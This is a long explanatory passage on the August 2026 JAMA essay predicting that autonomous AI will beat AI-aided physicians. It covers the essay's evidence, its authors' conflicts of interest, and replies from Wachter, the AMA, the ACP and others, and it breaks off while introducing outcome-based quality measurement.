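# Do AI models outperform doctors? The August 2026 JAMA article and its evidence

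## What the JAMA article is and how it was made

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* is an essay that JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, published on 17 August 2026. Its four authors argue that in work such as diagnosis and choosing treatment, AI acting without a doctor will probably soon give better care than doctors can, even doctors who have AI to help them. JAMA labels the essay a Perspective, which means it makes an argument rather than reporting new research. The authors ran no experiment for it and drew their conclusion from other people's experiments. Much of the press coverage nevertheless presented the essay as a study in which AI had beaten doctors.

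The lead author, Ezekiel Emanuel, is a physician and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former White House adviser on health policy. Abe Baker-Butler is a research fellow at the same university. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which provides primary care online, and Vinod Khosla, Neal's father, is a venture capitalist. They meant the essay to prompt action. In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Baker-Butler said that health system leaders had their "heads in the sand" about tasks that AI would do better alone, and Emanuel said that nobody would settle how to regulate, insure or pay for such care until they accepted that it was coming.

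### How the authors reviewed the evidence

Emanuel and Baker-Butler explained how the essay began in a reply to one of its critics, the physician Robert Wachter, who published it in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). In late 2025, Wachter had sent Emanuel the manuscript of a book about AI in medicine, which prompted Emanuel to turn to the research literature. Emanuel and Baker-Butler then reviewed what they describe as all articles comparing doctors with AI published since January 2024. They write that they chose that start date to make sure they looked at the best and most recent models.

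The essay describes a broader review, covering all published articles on AI in medicine since 1 January 2024. That would be many thousands of papers, so the narrower description is more believable. In a formal systematic review, researchers publish their search terms and their rules for including studies, so other people can repeat the search. Opinion essays don't have to include these details, so readers have to take more of the selection on trust.

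Most of the systems in these articles are large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made LLMs familiar to the public. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Early examples include OpenAI's o1, which appeared in late 2024, and its later model o3.

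Because the review's starting date applies to publication, a paper from the spring of 2024 could easily report on a model from early 2023. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that most of the studies did not cover reasoning models at all. The JAMA authors count this in AI's favor. They also point out, according to *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026), that many researchers tested the models off the shelf, without instructions suited to the clinical task. Both points give reasonable grounds to think that the published scores understate what newer systems can do. They also mean that the authors' forecast concerns systems that few of the studies tested.

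The authors also dismissed some evidence because it came from older or weaker models. They set aside a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 83 studies, which showed no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies had used older versions of ChatGPT. They discounted another study because its researchers had left out the strongest models available. The objection is reasonable, but it applies to some degree to the authors' own evidence because, as epocrates notes, newer models had already replaced GPT-4, o1-preview and o3 by the time the essay came out. The authors also cite at least one trial from 2023, which predates the period they chose to cover.

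They acknowledged results that went the other way. Medical Economics mentions a few studies since 2024 in which doctors alone matched or beat AI, such as in diagnosing paroxysmal atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes. Emanuel told Southwick that only a few of the studies took place in real clinical situations.

### The five tasks

The authors sort the evidence under five tasks, which they call cognitive:

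- taking a history, that is, asking patients about their symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family
- making a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's illness
- choosing the tests that will settle the diagnosis
- choosing treatment that agrees with published clinical guidelines
- managing chronic disease, where the evidence they cite concerns diabetes, high cholesterol, osteoarthritis and breast cancer

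The article's claim excludes surgery, childbirth, colonoscopy and other physical procedures, since no current robot can perform them unaided. It also excludes radiology. According to epocrates, the authors accept that a human and an AI together do best in that field, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists.

Each task can be done in three ways. A doctor can work without AI. In a hybrid, a clinician sees the AI's output and makes the final decision. With "AI alone", the AI's answer or decision takes effect without a clinician's review. Headlines can easily blur the last two, but the essay's argument depends on the difference between them. Few people in medicine now dispute that AI can help a doctor, and the American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both accept it in a supporting role. The authors predict, however, that giving the doctor the final say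 will make the result worse.

### Where the headline numbers come from

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is first on the list, so a doctor who ranks it second gets no credit for that case. Researchers often take their hardest cases from clinicopathological conferences (CPCs), which are published teaching cases, usually rare or puzzling, with a confirmed final diagnosis. Others use vignettes, which are written case summaries that an expert prepares for teaching or testing. A simulated consultation is a live conversation with a patient actor, who plays a patient from a script.

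AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for conversations with patients. MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator) has one model play several doctors who choose tests and work towards a diagnosis. In the table, the AI's figure comes first.

| Headline number | What it measures | Experiment behind it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% against 15.9% | Top-1 accuracy | OpenAI's o3 on 377 complex cases; 20 internal medicine physicians on 302 cases | Medical Economics |
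| 97% against 50% | Favorable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint | AMIE and physicians in 159 simulated consultations | Medical Economics |
| About four times as many correct diagnoses, at 19.1% lower cost per case | Diagnosis and spending on tests | MAI-DxO, with an $8,000 budget, and physicians without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, on 56 difficult cases | Medical Economics |
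| 90% against 37% | Cases with appropriate treatment | AMIE and primary care physicians in 159 simulated consultations | epocrates |
| 92% against 76% | Median score for diagnostic reasoning | GPT-4 alone and physicians using GPT-4, on cases drawn from real patients | epocrates |
| 15 days against more than 56 | Median time to the best insulin dose | Voice-based AI and standard dosing by physicians, in a 2023 randomized trial in type 2 diabetes | Medical Economics |

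The 92% and 76% are the only pair in the table that compares AI alone with a hybrid. The other rows compare AI with doctors who had no AI.

In October 2026, Fox Business published a different Microsoft figure. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reported that the company's new tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. That report came out two months after the essay and is not the source of the numbers above.

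### How an essay came to be called research

The mislabeling of the essay as research seems to have started with JAMA's own publicity. The Medical Republic, an Australian news site for doctors, reported in *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* that JAMA's press release on EurekAlert, a website that carries news releases about research, called the essay a "peer-reviewed study". The site was openly hostile to the essay, so its account of the release deserves some caution, but the quotation is specific, and such a label would explain much of what followed. Forbes wrote of "new research". Khosla Ventures, Vinod Khosla's investment firm, then published a write-up of the coverage that, according to The Medical Republic, also called the essay "research".

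Calling the article a "peer-reviewed study" is misleading because "study" implies that the authors gathered data. The article could still have been peer-reviewed, since a journal can send an opinion essay to outside reviewers, who may check whether the argument is coherent and whether the writers have quoted their sources fairly.

Other outlets used the vaguer word "paper". *AI Has Human Doctors Asking* (2026), from MATR, reposted the opening of a WIRED report that used the word in its summary line, and Southwick used it too. Academics call anything in a journal a paper, and the authors themselves use the term, but to most other readers it suggests an experiment, or at least some findings. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), described a new paper whose authors had combed through hundreds of studies. This is closer to the truth because it at least makes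 clear that other people did the studies.

Many writers correctly described the article as opinion, some of them within two days. Axios reporter Owens (2026) called it a "provocative opinion piece" in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, and Medical Economics called it a perspective essay. Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026), a briefing for health-care managers, also used "opinion piece" and attributed the 60% and 16% figures to a study cited in the article. The San Francisco physician Sumant Ranji called it a "provocative commentary" in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. Sources differ on the publication date. Medical Economics gave 14 August and IT之家 gave September, while Owens and epocrates gave Monday 17 August.

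News reports also dropped some of the authors' hedges. The authors write that generative AI "rivals or outperforms" doctors at the five tasks, which could mean that it only equals them at some. Medical Economics reported that AI "already" surpasses doctors in at least five areas, and IT之家 likewise reported that AI had overtaken them. The authors expect AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. Emanuel made a similarly modest claim in a follow-up for the health news site STAT, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (2026), which the University of Pennsylvania's business school listed on its website as opinion.

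### The authors' interests

Neal Khosla's company, Curai, would gain directly if regulators let AI treat patients without a doctor's review. Southwick quotes a post in which Khosla wrote that Curai's founders set out to prove that AI could outperform humans at the core cognitive work of medicine. Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI, which made two of the models in the table, o3 and GPT-4. He has disclosed the family investment elsewhere. In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, an essay with a co-author, he wrote that he had put money into a primary-care start-up that his son co-founded, and described it as a business in which doctors supervise AI assistants. The JAMA authors expect AI alone to overtake this kind of hybrid, so the commercial interest lies more in how the rules change next than in defending the service as he described it.

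Emanuel's commercial ties have drawn less attention. epocrates counts only two authors, the Khoslas, as having commercial positions in the field. The Medical Republic adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, a firm that invests in health-care companies. It names no comparable interest for Baker-Butler but objects that he has no medical or technical training.

Kent Anderson, a writer on scientific publishing, gave the harshest verdict, calling the essay "basically an ad in editorial clothing", The Medical Republic reported. Anderson also noted that Vinod Khosla had posted "Game mostly over for human doctors vs. AI?" on X as soon as it appeared. The Medical Republic itself criticized the editors. It conceded that JAMA does not hide who the authors are, but argued that the journal should have warned readers how much the authors' interests might influence the argument.

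The oncologist Vinay Prasad agreed that the authors profit from AI companies but saw nothing unusual in it. He thought the vast majority of essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend, such as doctors who consult for a drug's maker or earn money by implanting a device. He found some of the disclosures ridiculous, such as Emanuel's fee for a lecture at a San Francisco teaching hospital, and argued that disclosing everything makes the relevant conflicts harder to notice. He would be happy for JAMA to publish replies from unconflicted writers, provided it did so for every conflicted article.

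The Medical Republic, which is on the other side of the dispute, cites an audit of JAMA's 2016 editorials on drugs and devices. Among those with a US-based physician as an author, nearly 22% involved someone with a financial tie to the product under discussion. The figure is ten years old and leaves out looser ties of the kind Prasad has in mind. It supports the view that such conflicts are familiar at JAMA, but it is far too low to support the claim that nearly everyone has them.

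Prasad's reply also leaves open how much the conflict should count. The conflict has little bearing on the numbers in the table, which other researchers produced and anyone can look up. It matters more for the authors' own decisions about which studies to set aside, how much weight to give simulated cases, and how to get from those results to a forecast for 2030.

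## The case for AI working without a doctor

The authors get from past test results to a forecast for 2030 in a few steps, most of which appear in the extract they published from *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*:

1. Generative AI already rivals or outperforms licensed doctors at the five cognitive tasks.
2. The gap will probably widen, because models are improving quickly while doctors risk losing skill as they rely on AI.
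3. Where AI alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, it is also better than a doctor and AI together, so a doctor who corrects the AI will tend to make its work worse.
4. Therefore AI alone will probably give better care at these tasks than doctors can, with or without AI's help.

The claim about the five tasks summarizes findings that anyone can check against the published studies. The claim that the gap will widen is a forecast. The claim that doctors make AI perform worse generalizes from past experiments, chiefly a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 of them, and becomes a forecast when the article applies it to future models and working clinics. The conclusion is also a forecast, which the article calls "unsettling" but probable, according to epocrates.

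The argument depends on the widening gap between AI and doctors, because the rule about hybrids applies only where AI is consistently ahead. If AI merely equals doctors at taking a history, the rule gives no reason to remove the doctor. It seems fairly likely that AI will pull ahead. Prasad, who thinks the essay's central claim is entirely plausible, points out that AI is already producing mathematical proofs that no human has managed.

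Better models don't by themselves favor AI working alone, though, because the doctor in a hybrid gets the better model too. The argument still depends on the article's rule that the doctor makes things worse. The article offers chess as one precedent. According to Medical Economics, the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, an unaided human last beat an unaided computer in 2005, and by 2017 AI alone had overtaken even the best teams of humans and computers. These dates fit the article's prediction about where medicine will end up, but they fit the rule less well, because they suggest that mixed teams could stay competitive for years after computers had surpassed unaided humans. With a similar lag in medicine, hybrids would stay competitive well past 2030.

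### When a second opinion does harm

Emanuel told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can also introduce errors, and that their corrections are more likely to be mistakes as the AI gets better.

Adding a doctor to an AI helps only if the doctor corrects more errors than they introduce. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and the doctor corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrules a share *f* of its correct answers, the two together are right in *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*c* of cases. This is an improvement only if (1 − *p*)*c* is larger than *pf*. An AI that is right 99.9% of the time makes ten errors in 10,000 cases. A doctor who corrects all ten still does net harm if they wrongly overrule eleven of the 9,990 correct answers.

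When the AI is less accurate, a doctor can wrongly change more of its correct answers and still improve the overall result. If the AI is right in 90% of cases and the doctor corrects half of its errors, the doctor helps as long as they wrongly change fewer than about 5.6% of its correct answers. At 60% accuracy, which was o3's score on complex cases, that limit rises to a third. None of the accuracy scores behind the essay's headlines is near 99.9%, so Emanuel's example describes a future system.

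By the same arithmetic, a doctor who is worse than the AI on average can still improve on its answers if they can tell which ones to distrust. Whether real doctors can do this has to be tested in experiments.

### The forecast for 2030

The JAMA article, as quoted by Owens, predicts that by 2030 "superior autonomous AI will likely be ready to be deployed" for real-world cognitive tasks in "some, maybe many, workflows". A workflow is a routine piece of clinical work, such as renewing a prescription or adjusting a dose of insulin. According to IT之家, which relayed WIRED's report, Emanuel defended the forecast by stressing that it looks four years ahead and asking whether anyone doubts that AI will be far more advanced by then.

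As worded, the forecast would be hard to prove wrong. A single workflow would satisfy "some", and "ready" does not require anyone to use the system. On a loose reading, it may have come true already. In Utah, the company Doctronic has a chatbot that renews prescriptions, part of what Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026) called a "controversial policy experiment". According to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, Doctronic also offers an "AI doctor" that discusses symptoms, suggests diagnoses and sometimes refers people to a human physician. But permission to operate does not show that a chatbot does better than a doctor who has the same software. A lack of such services in 2030 would not refute the forecast either, because the law might have kept a superior system out of use.

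The title of Emanuel and Baker-Butler's STAT article is easier to test. It drops "likely" and "ready" and says that AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some tasks by 2030. Editors often write headlines, so Emanuel and Baker-Butler may not have chosen the firmer wording, but the title is right to compare AI with physicians who use it.

A fair test would take one of the five tasks, randomly assign real patients to AI alone or to a doctor using the same AI, and compare the patients' health afterward. Measuring health matters because, as Ranji points out, researchers who study quality of care have long distinguished what clinicians do from what happens to patients. The forecast will be wrong if good trials cover all five tasks by the end of 2030 and AI alone comes out ahead in none of them, and it will remain unproven if nobody runs the trials.

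### The argument from human error

Wachter had compared doctors to doormen, who do more for a building than open its door. In their September reply, which Wachter published, Emanuel and Baker-Butler wrote that keeping a doorman doesn't kill people, whereas doctors make "many, many deadly mistakes". Their main figure is about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year.

The number does appear in the paper they cite, but it covers more than wrong diagnoses. The researchers combined three earlier studies of American outpatients. One searched for unusual return visits after a primary care appointment, another searched for warning signs of colorectal cancer that nobody had followed up, and the third examined consecutive cases of lung cancer. Reviewers read the patients' records and counted an error wherever clinicians had missed a chance to make a correct or timely diagnosis from the available evidence.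 Extrapolating to the whole country, the researchers estimated that such errors affect 5.08% of adults a year, or about 12 million people.

A late diagnosis therefore counts as an error, as does a wrong one. The researchers estimated that about half of the errors could be harmful, a much weaker claim than "deadly". The introduction to *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, a 2025 study, also strengthens the claim, describing nearly half of the 12 million errors as "causing serious harm".

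The rough scale of the American figure is believable. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* reviewed records from 21 English general practices and found missed diagnostic opportunities in 4.3% of consultations. That rate is per consultation, while the American figure is per adult per year, so the two agree less closely than they seem to. Emanuel was more cautious a week before the reply came out, when he told Southwick that the rate of misdiagnosis is high "but we don't know exactly how high".

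The causes of doctors' errors are more informative than the total, which can't show that AI would make fewer. *Types and origins of diagnostic errors in primary care settings* (2013) examined the records of confirmed errors at two sites. According to I.M. Matters (2013), there were problems with taking the history in 56.3% of cases and with ordering further tests in 57.4%, and the record contained no differential diagnosis in 81.1%. These tasks are all on the JAMA article's list, and an LLM can produce a differential diagnosis every time. But the physical examination was a problem in 47.4% of cases, and an LLM can't press on a patient's abdomen. Some errors also arose in referrals to other clinicians (19.5%) or in keeping track of results (14.7%).

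So AI could plausibly prevent many of these errors. But the figures aren't evidence that AI alone would do better than a doctor with AI, who would also see the list of possible diagnoses.

The same difficulty affects the reply's figure on prescribing. The American Geriatrics Society publishes the Beers Criteria, a list of drugs that older people should generally avoid, including certain sedatives and stomach-acid drugs. Emanuel and Baker-Butler write that between 15% and 35% of older people living outside institutions receive a prescription for a listed drug, though such a drug is sometimes the right choice for a particular patient. Ordinary software can check a prescription against the list and warn the doctor, so the figure supports removing the doctor only if doctors ignore good warnings more often than they rightly overrule bad ones.

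### The comparison with self-driving cars

Emanuel and Baker-Butler compare keeping a doctor in the loop to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features instead of using autonomous vehicles. They write that these drivers still kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless taxis would.

Waymo's safety record is good. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* reports 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury over more than 220 million miles in the areas where the company operates. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* puts the reduction at roughly 80% to 90% across many measures of harm. But The Argument also quotes the expert Henry Liu, who said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. The safety engineer Philip Koopman thinks that Waymo overstates its results and that it will take years to establish the effect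 at scale.

The claim about deaths is weaker than the claim about injuries. American traffic crashes kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven, so at the average human rate, 220 million miles would produce two or three deaths. That is too few to support a figure as precise as 70%.

Even if the figure is right, the comparison reverses the roles. In a car with safety features, the human drives and the machine steps in to prevent a mistake, whereas in the hybrid that the authors criticize, the AI proposes an answer and the human steps in. A closer match would be a driverless car with a person on hand to take over or advise. Waymo, the best-known success of autonomous driving, has something like this. According to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, remote human workers, some overseas, help the cars when they get stuck.

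Medical AI also lacks a record comparable to Waymo's miles on real roads, as most of its evidence comes from simulations. Such a record would be harder to build in medicine. Crashes are usually obvious at once, but *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* explains that diagnostic errors are hard to observe as they happen and often go undetected. A clinic could use an AI for months without learning how often it was wrong. In a 2026 KevinMD podcast, Wachter draws the opposite lesson from Waymo, treating it as a model of how to build trust in small steps and so avoid a catastrophic setback.

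The comparison does support a more modest point. Emanuel told Southwick that people forgive "death by human" more readily than death by machine. If an AI proved safer than the available doctors, rejecting it because it sometimes kills would lead to more deaths, but someone has to establish first that it is safer.

### What the authors concede

Emanuel and Baker-Butler accept that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. In their September reply, they point to an exception, a study of 461 real visits in which AI questioned patients online and then recommended treatment. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports that the AI's recommendations were optimal in 77.1% of cases and the doctors' in 67.1%, although the doctors could see the AI's advice.

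This is much better evidence for their case than a written test, but it covers a small part of medicine. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the patients were using virtual urgent care for simple complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary. In 21% of cases, the AI's confidence was too low for it to recommend anything, and a human had to take over.

Medical Economics adds that doctors matched or beat AI in some cases with atypical features, and that LLMs can behave unpredictably when researchers try to make them fail. These concessions matter because a doctor's check could be most useful in unusual cases. The JAMA article's exception for radiology is consistent with its rule, because AI alone does not reliably outperform doctors there and so does not meet the condition for removing the human.

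Emanuel sees a continuing need for people even outside physical procedures. He told Southwick that AI will "inevitably" make mistakes, and that hospitals will need skilled doctors who can manage without it during power cuts and cyberattacks. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that doctors will lose their skills. A hospital that wants such doctors will have to give them regular practice at work that AI normally does, and by the article's reasoning, patients would get slightly worse care while the doctors practiced.

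### Why they wrote it now

Emanuel blames the shortage of real-world studies on the lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment. Hospitals can't easily test AI without a doctor until those rules exist, and health leaders have little reason to write them while they believe that a doctor will always be in charge. Emanuel and his coauthors want to break this cycle by persuading leaders to accept autonomous AI before trial results are available.

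This is a good reason to plan, even if the forecast is uncertain. Physicians Practice says clinics buying software that requires a doctor to approve every output should ask the vendor how that step will change as the models improve. Rules written now could also allow the missing trials without permitting general use.

Prasad thinks both the authors and their critics are wasting effort on what AI might do, and he prefers medical debates about what a doctor should do in clinic tomorrow. But some decisions, especially about training, must be made before we know what AI will be able to do. Emanuel wants medical schools to emphasize empathy and connecting with patients more, and to recognize that AI will be better than any student at some tasks. A student who started at an American medical school in 2026 will normally graduate in 2030 and finish specialist training in 2033 at the earliest.

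## The case for keeping doctors in charge

Wachter, whose book manuscript first got Emanuel interested in the subject, agrees with much of the JAMA article. In a passage that Emanuel and Baker-Butler quote, he accepts that AI will often beat humans at diagnosis and treatment decisions when it has "a curated set of facts", and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He still thinks the best care will come from doctors who use AI. Ranji and some other critics think the question of who does better will stay open until researchers measure what happens to patients. A good enough trial could settle Ranji's doubts, but Wachter's argument is partly about things that medical trials seldom measure.

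### Wachter's doorman

Wachter chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. According to *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, he predicts in his book *A Giant Leap* that doctors with AI will provide the highest tier of care and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". Economy and first-class passengers arrive at the same time, so the comparison fits best if AI alone is about as accurate as a doctor with AI and the doctor makes the experience better. If the JAMA article is right about accuracy, patients who pay extra for a doctor will get slightly worse medical care, though the visit will be more pleasant.

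Wachter calls facts curated when somebody has already questioned the patient and picked out what matters. He argues that patients usually don't know which details are important, so a doctor has to draw them out. He cites an Oxford study in which chatbots did much worse at diagnosis when laypeople described the case than when researchers supplied a written summary.

A commenter on Prasad's post about the JAMA article argues that in every study where AI outperformed doctors, a human expert had assembled and checked the case beforehand, leaving a participating doctor with nothing to correct. Real records are less reliable, and the commenter describes one that showed the same patient as pregnant and due for prostate-cancer screening. This difference could well explain why doctors add little in experiments and might add more in a clinic. But "every study" is an overstatement, because in the 461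 online visits that Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite, the AI collected the facts from the patients itself.

Wachter doesn't expect doctors to keep this advantage. Like the JAMA authors, he thinks AI will eventually learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the problem, which many doctors until recently thought only a human could do. His long-term argument for doctors therefore depends on the rest of their work, which he compares to a doorman's.

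Wachter uses the example of a hotel doorman to argue that diagnosis and choice of treatment are the visible part of a doctor's job, and that the JAMA article gives "short shrift" to the rest. As IBISWorld's *The Doorman Fallacy* (2026) explains, the advertising executive Rory Sutherland used the term in his 2019 book *Alchemy* for the mistake of reducing a job to its most visible task. A hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door also loses the status he gave the hotel, his deterrent effect and his relationships with guests. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly tells the story of a Chicago hotel where taxis stopped less often after automatic doors were installed.

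He described some of the rest in an April interview, KevinMD's *Gradually, then suddenly* (2026). He wants a human to tell patients that they have cancer or kidney failure. He thinks people will still need to bring teams together and make good use of each member's skills. He can't foresee an AI deciding whether someone starts chemotherapy or has surgery. He also imagines a new Alzheimer's drug that costs $50,000, slows the disease by three months and carries a 1% risk of a brain bleed. Whether to suggest it depends on how much those three months are worth, and if software makes the suggestion, an insurer or a hospital may have set that value.

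The drug example is the most persuasive of these because no score on a diagnostic test could settle it. It shows that someone should ask what the patient wants before anyone recommends the drug. It is less clear that a doctor has to do the asking, since doctors have financial incentives too and an AI can also ask.

Wachter expects patients to still want a human when the stakes are high or the news is bad. He is much less sure about routine care. He told KevinMD that AI will almost certainly be able to do a fair amount of primary care doctors' current work, more cheaply and conveniently, and that younger patients may come to see a doctor's visit as a transaction. When his interviewer, physician Kevin Pho, called the doctor-patient relationship sacred, Wachter replied that it was "a man-made construct", partly there to make doctors feel important, and that patients would decide. He also warned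 that doctors are "rooting for the humans because we are them", so by his own account his prediction about patients still needs testing.

### What the doctors' organizations want

Two days after the JAMA article appeared, the American Medical Association (AMA) released a framework for the doctor's role, written with the Digital Medicine Society, a non-profit group. Work on the framework began before the article appeared, although the timing made it look like a reply. An agenda from the Digital Medicine Society (2026) shows that the two organizations held a working session for it on 21 May.

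The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) gives doctors five "enduring responsibilities". Two mainly concern individual patients. It says doctors should keep patients' trust through human connection and use clinical judgment, which includes weighing risks against a patient's own goals. The other three mostly concern the profession's influence. Doctors should lead changes in medical practice, oversee the use of technology and prepare the next generation.

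The framework leaves a lot of room for AI. Its aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today", and some work would move to technology, other staff or patients, with doctors helping to decide which. The framework doesn't list these tasks or specify, for example, whether an AI may adjust insulin doses without a doctor's signature. The AMA's own summary, *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine*, describes it as a foundation for later work, without detailed instructions for today.

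Moving the easy work to AI could also overload doctors. Wachter told KevinMD that if software manages patients with simple high blood pressure, a doctor's day may consist entirely of difficult cases, and the mental load could become almost impossible to handle.

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, was blunter than the framework. *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (Physicians Practice, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "cannot replace physician judgment" when the association's House of Delegates adopted the policies in June. He responded to the JAMA article by arguing that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and that judgment and intuition matter as well as accuracy, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. "It's an art," he told Owens. He also asked whether anyone with chest pain would really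 want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room.

Most people would probably say no. But chest pain may require a procedure to open a blocked artery, and the JAMA article leaves physical procedures to humans. Whyte also questioned whether "simply performing a diagnostic test" counts as practicing medicine, but the article claims AI is good at choosing tests. His point about tasks is stronger, but it doesn't establish who should do them. A doctor who misses a cancer has failed at a very important task, however well they do everything else. To answer the JAMA article, Whyte would have to show that a doctor's judgment improves the result, or that patients would accept a less accurate diagnosis to have a doctor's judgment.

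The framework also cites no evidence for its prediction that patients will continue to rely on doctors for discernment and accountability "that technology alone cannot" provide. The first objective of the May session was to set out doctors' "enduring, non-delegable responsibilities", so the participants began from the premise that such responsibilities exist. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman also think AI cannot take on accountability, but whether it can is as much a legal question as a medical one.

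The American College of Physicians (ACP), whose 163,000 members are internal medicine doctors, related specialists and medical students, said in a policy paper (2024) that AI should enhance human intelligence, not replace it. The JAMA article quotes the college as wanting AI "limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". In a position paper released two weeks after the JAMA article, the ACP (2026) accepts that AI can make care better and more efficient, but wants doctors to use it in ways that preserve their own judgment. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) adds that the college wants to prevent deskilling, which is one of the two reasons the JAMA article gives for expecting the gap between AI and doctors to widen.

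The ACP's case is mainly ethical. Its paper, as epocrates quotes it, bases the use of AI on a code that "puts patient care above self-interest" and on the profession's privilege of regulating itself. Putting patients first could eventually conflict with the college's own policy, because if good trials showed that patients do better when AI makes a decision alone, doctors would have to let it do so.

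The AMA also has an interest in the outcome, because it represents doctors, whose income and standing depend on it. The JAMA authors have a stake in health technology, and Anjana Sharma, a primary care physician in San Francisco, wonders in *Insights from Anjana Sharma, MD, MAS, on healthcare, AI, ethics, and thought pieces* whether this is "the strongest possible conflict of interest". EMARKETER reports a survey by Sermo, an online network for doctors, in which 99% said that doctors should keep final authority over recommendations made with AI, and none thought that AI should manage routine decisions without oversight. The survey shows how much resistance to expect from doctors, but it is weak evidence about what is best for patients, who Wachter thinks will ultimately decide the question.

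### How well the replies work

Emanuel and Baker-Butler's main answer to Wachter is that keeping doctors leads to deaths, while keeping doormen does not. They also ask whether doctors' other contributions will outweigh the accuracy lost by keeping them involved. That is the right question, but pointing to doctors' errors answers only part of it, because some of those other contributions may save lives too. For example, a patient who trusts a doctor may mention an embarrassing symptom or keep taking an unpleasant drug. Nobody in this exchange has estimated how often that happens, so the reply shows that keeping doctors involved could do harm, but not that the harm would outweigh the benefits.

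The reply also treats keeping a doctor and letting the doctor overrule the AI as the same thing. A hotel can install an automatic door and still employ someone to greet guests. Similarly, a clinic could let AI make the diagnosis and have a doctor explain it and discuss what comes next. The doctor couldn't then overrule a correct diagnosis, and patients would keep much of what Wachter values. The risk of deadly errors is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the doorman argument, but that argument doesn't justify giving doctors the final say. To justify that, Wachter needs cases like the Alzheimer's drug, where the decision itself depends on the patient's values, or evidence that doctors catch more mistakes than they introduce.

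So far, the evidence on doctors working with AI gives Wachter's case little support. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which Medical Economics describes, found that doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter also repeats a concern from the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello, who questions whether it is fair to rely on a doctor to catch an error after the AI has been right the last 20 times.

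Prasad addresses the argument about comfort by suggesting that hour-long conversations about the end of life take up 5% of an oncologist's week. Even in those conversations, he says, the person consoling the patient could be a palliative care doctor, a nurse or a medical student. He imagines the JAMA authors would prefer AI plus a local oncology nurse, chosen for bedside manner, who visits the patient at home.

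The 5% is a guess, and it leaves out the reassurance that doctors give in ordinary appointments. But Prasad is right that patients who need a human don't necessarily need a specialist. Wachter made a similar point in April, when he told KevinMD that patients might choose someone cheaper and less trained for the relationship and rely on AI for the knowledge. Prasad's answer works less well when a patient has to choose between chemotherapy and surgery, because the fear and the medical facts come up together. A nurse would have to rely on the AI for the facts, so the patient's safety would depend on the AI's accuracy.

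Patients may not always need a human for comfort either. *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (Kolata, 2026) describes how Jonathan Chen, an internist at Stanford, rehearses with a chatbot before talking to a dying patient about a feeding tube. He plays the patient and then the doctor, and the chatbot is so good at finding ways to talk to patients that he feels uncomfortable. After his own treatment, the bioethicist John Lantos concluded that chatbots had understood what was going on better than his doctors had. He predicts that AI will become "both the brains and the heart" of medicine while doctors insert the stents. Lantos is only one patient, and an unusually well-informed one, and Chen is only rehearsing for a conversation with a human. Still, both accounts make it harder to assume that empathy will remain a doctor's advantage.

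### Waiting for outcomes

Ranji's argument comes from quality improvement, the effort to measure how well hospitals and clinics work and make them better. The field follows the physician Avedis Donabedian in dividing quality into structure (what a clinic has, such as its staff and equipment), process (what clinicians do) and outcome (what happens to patients).

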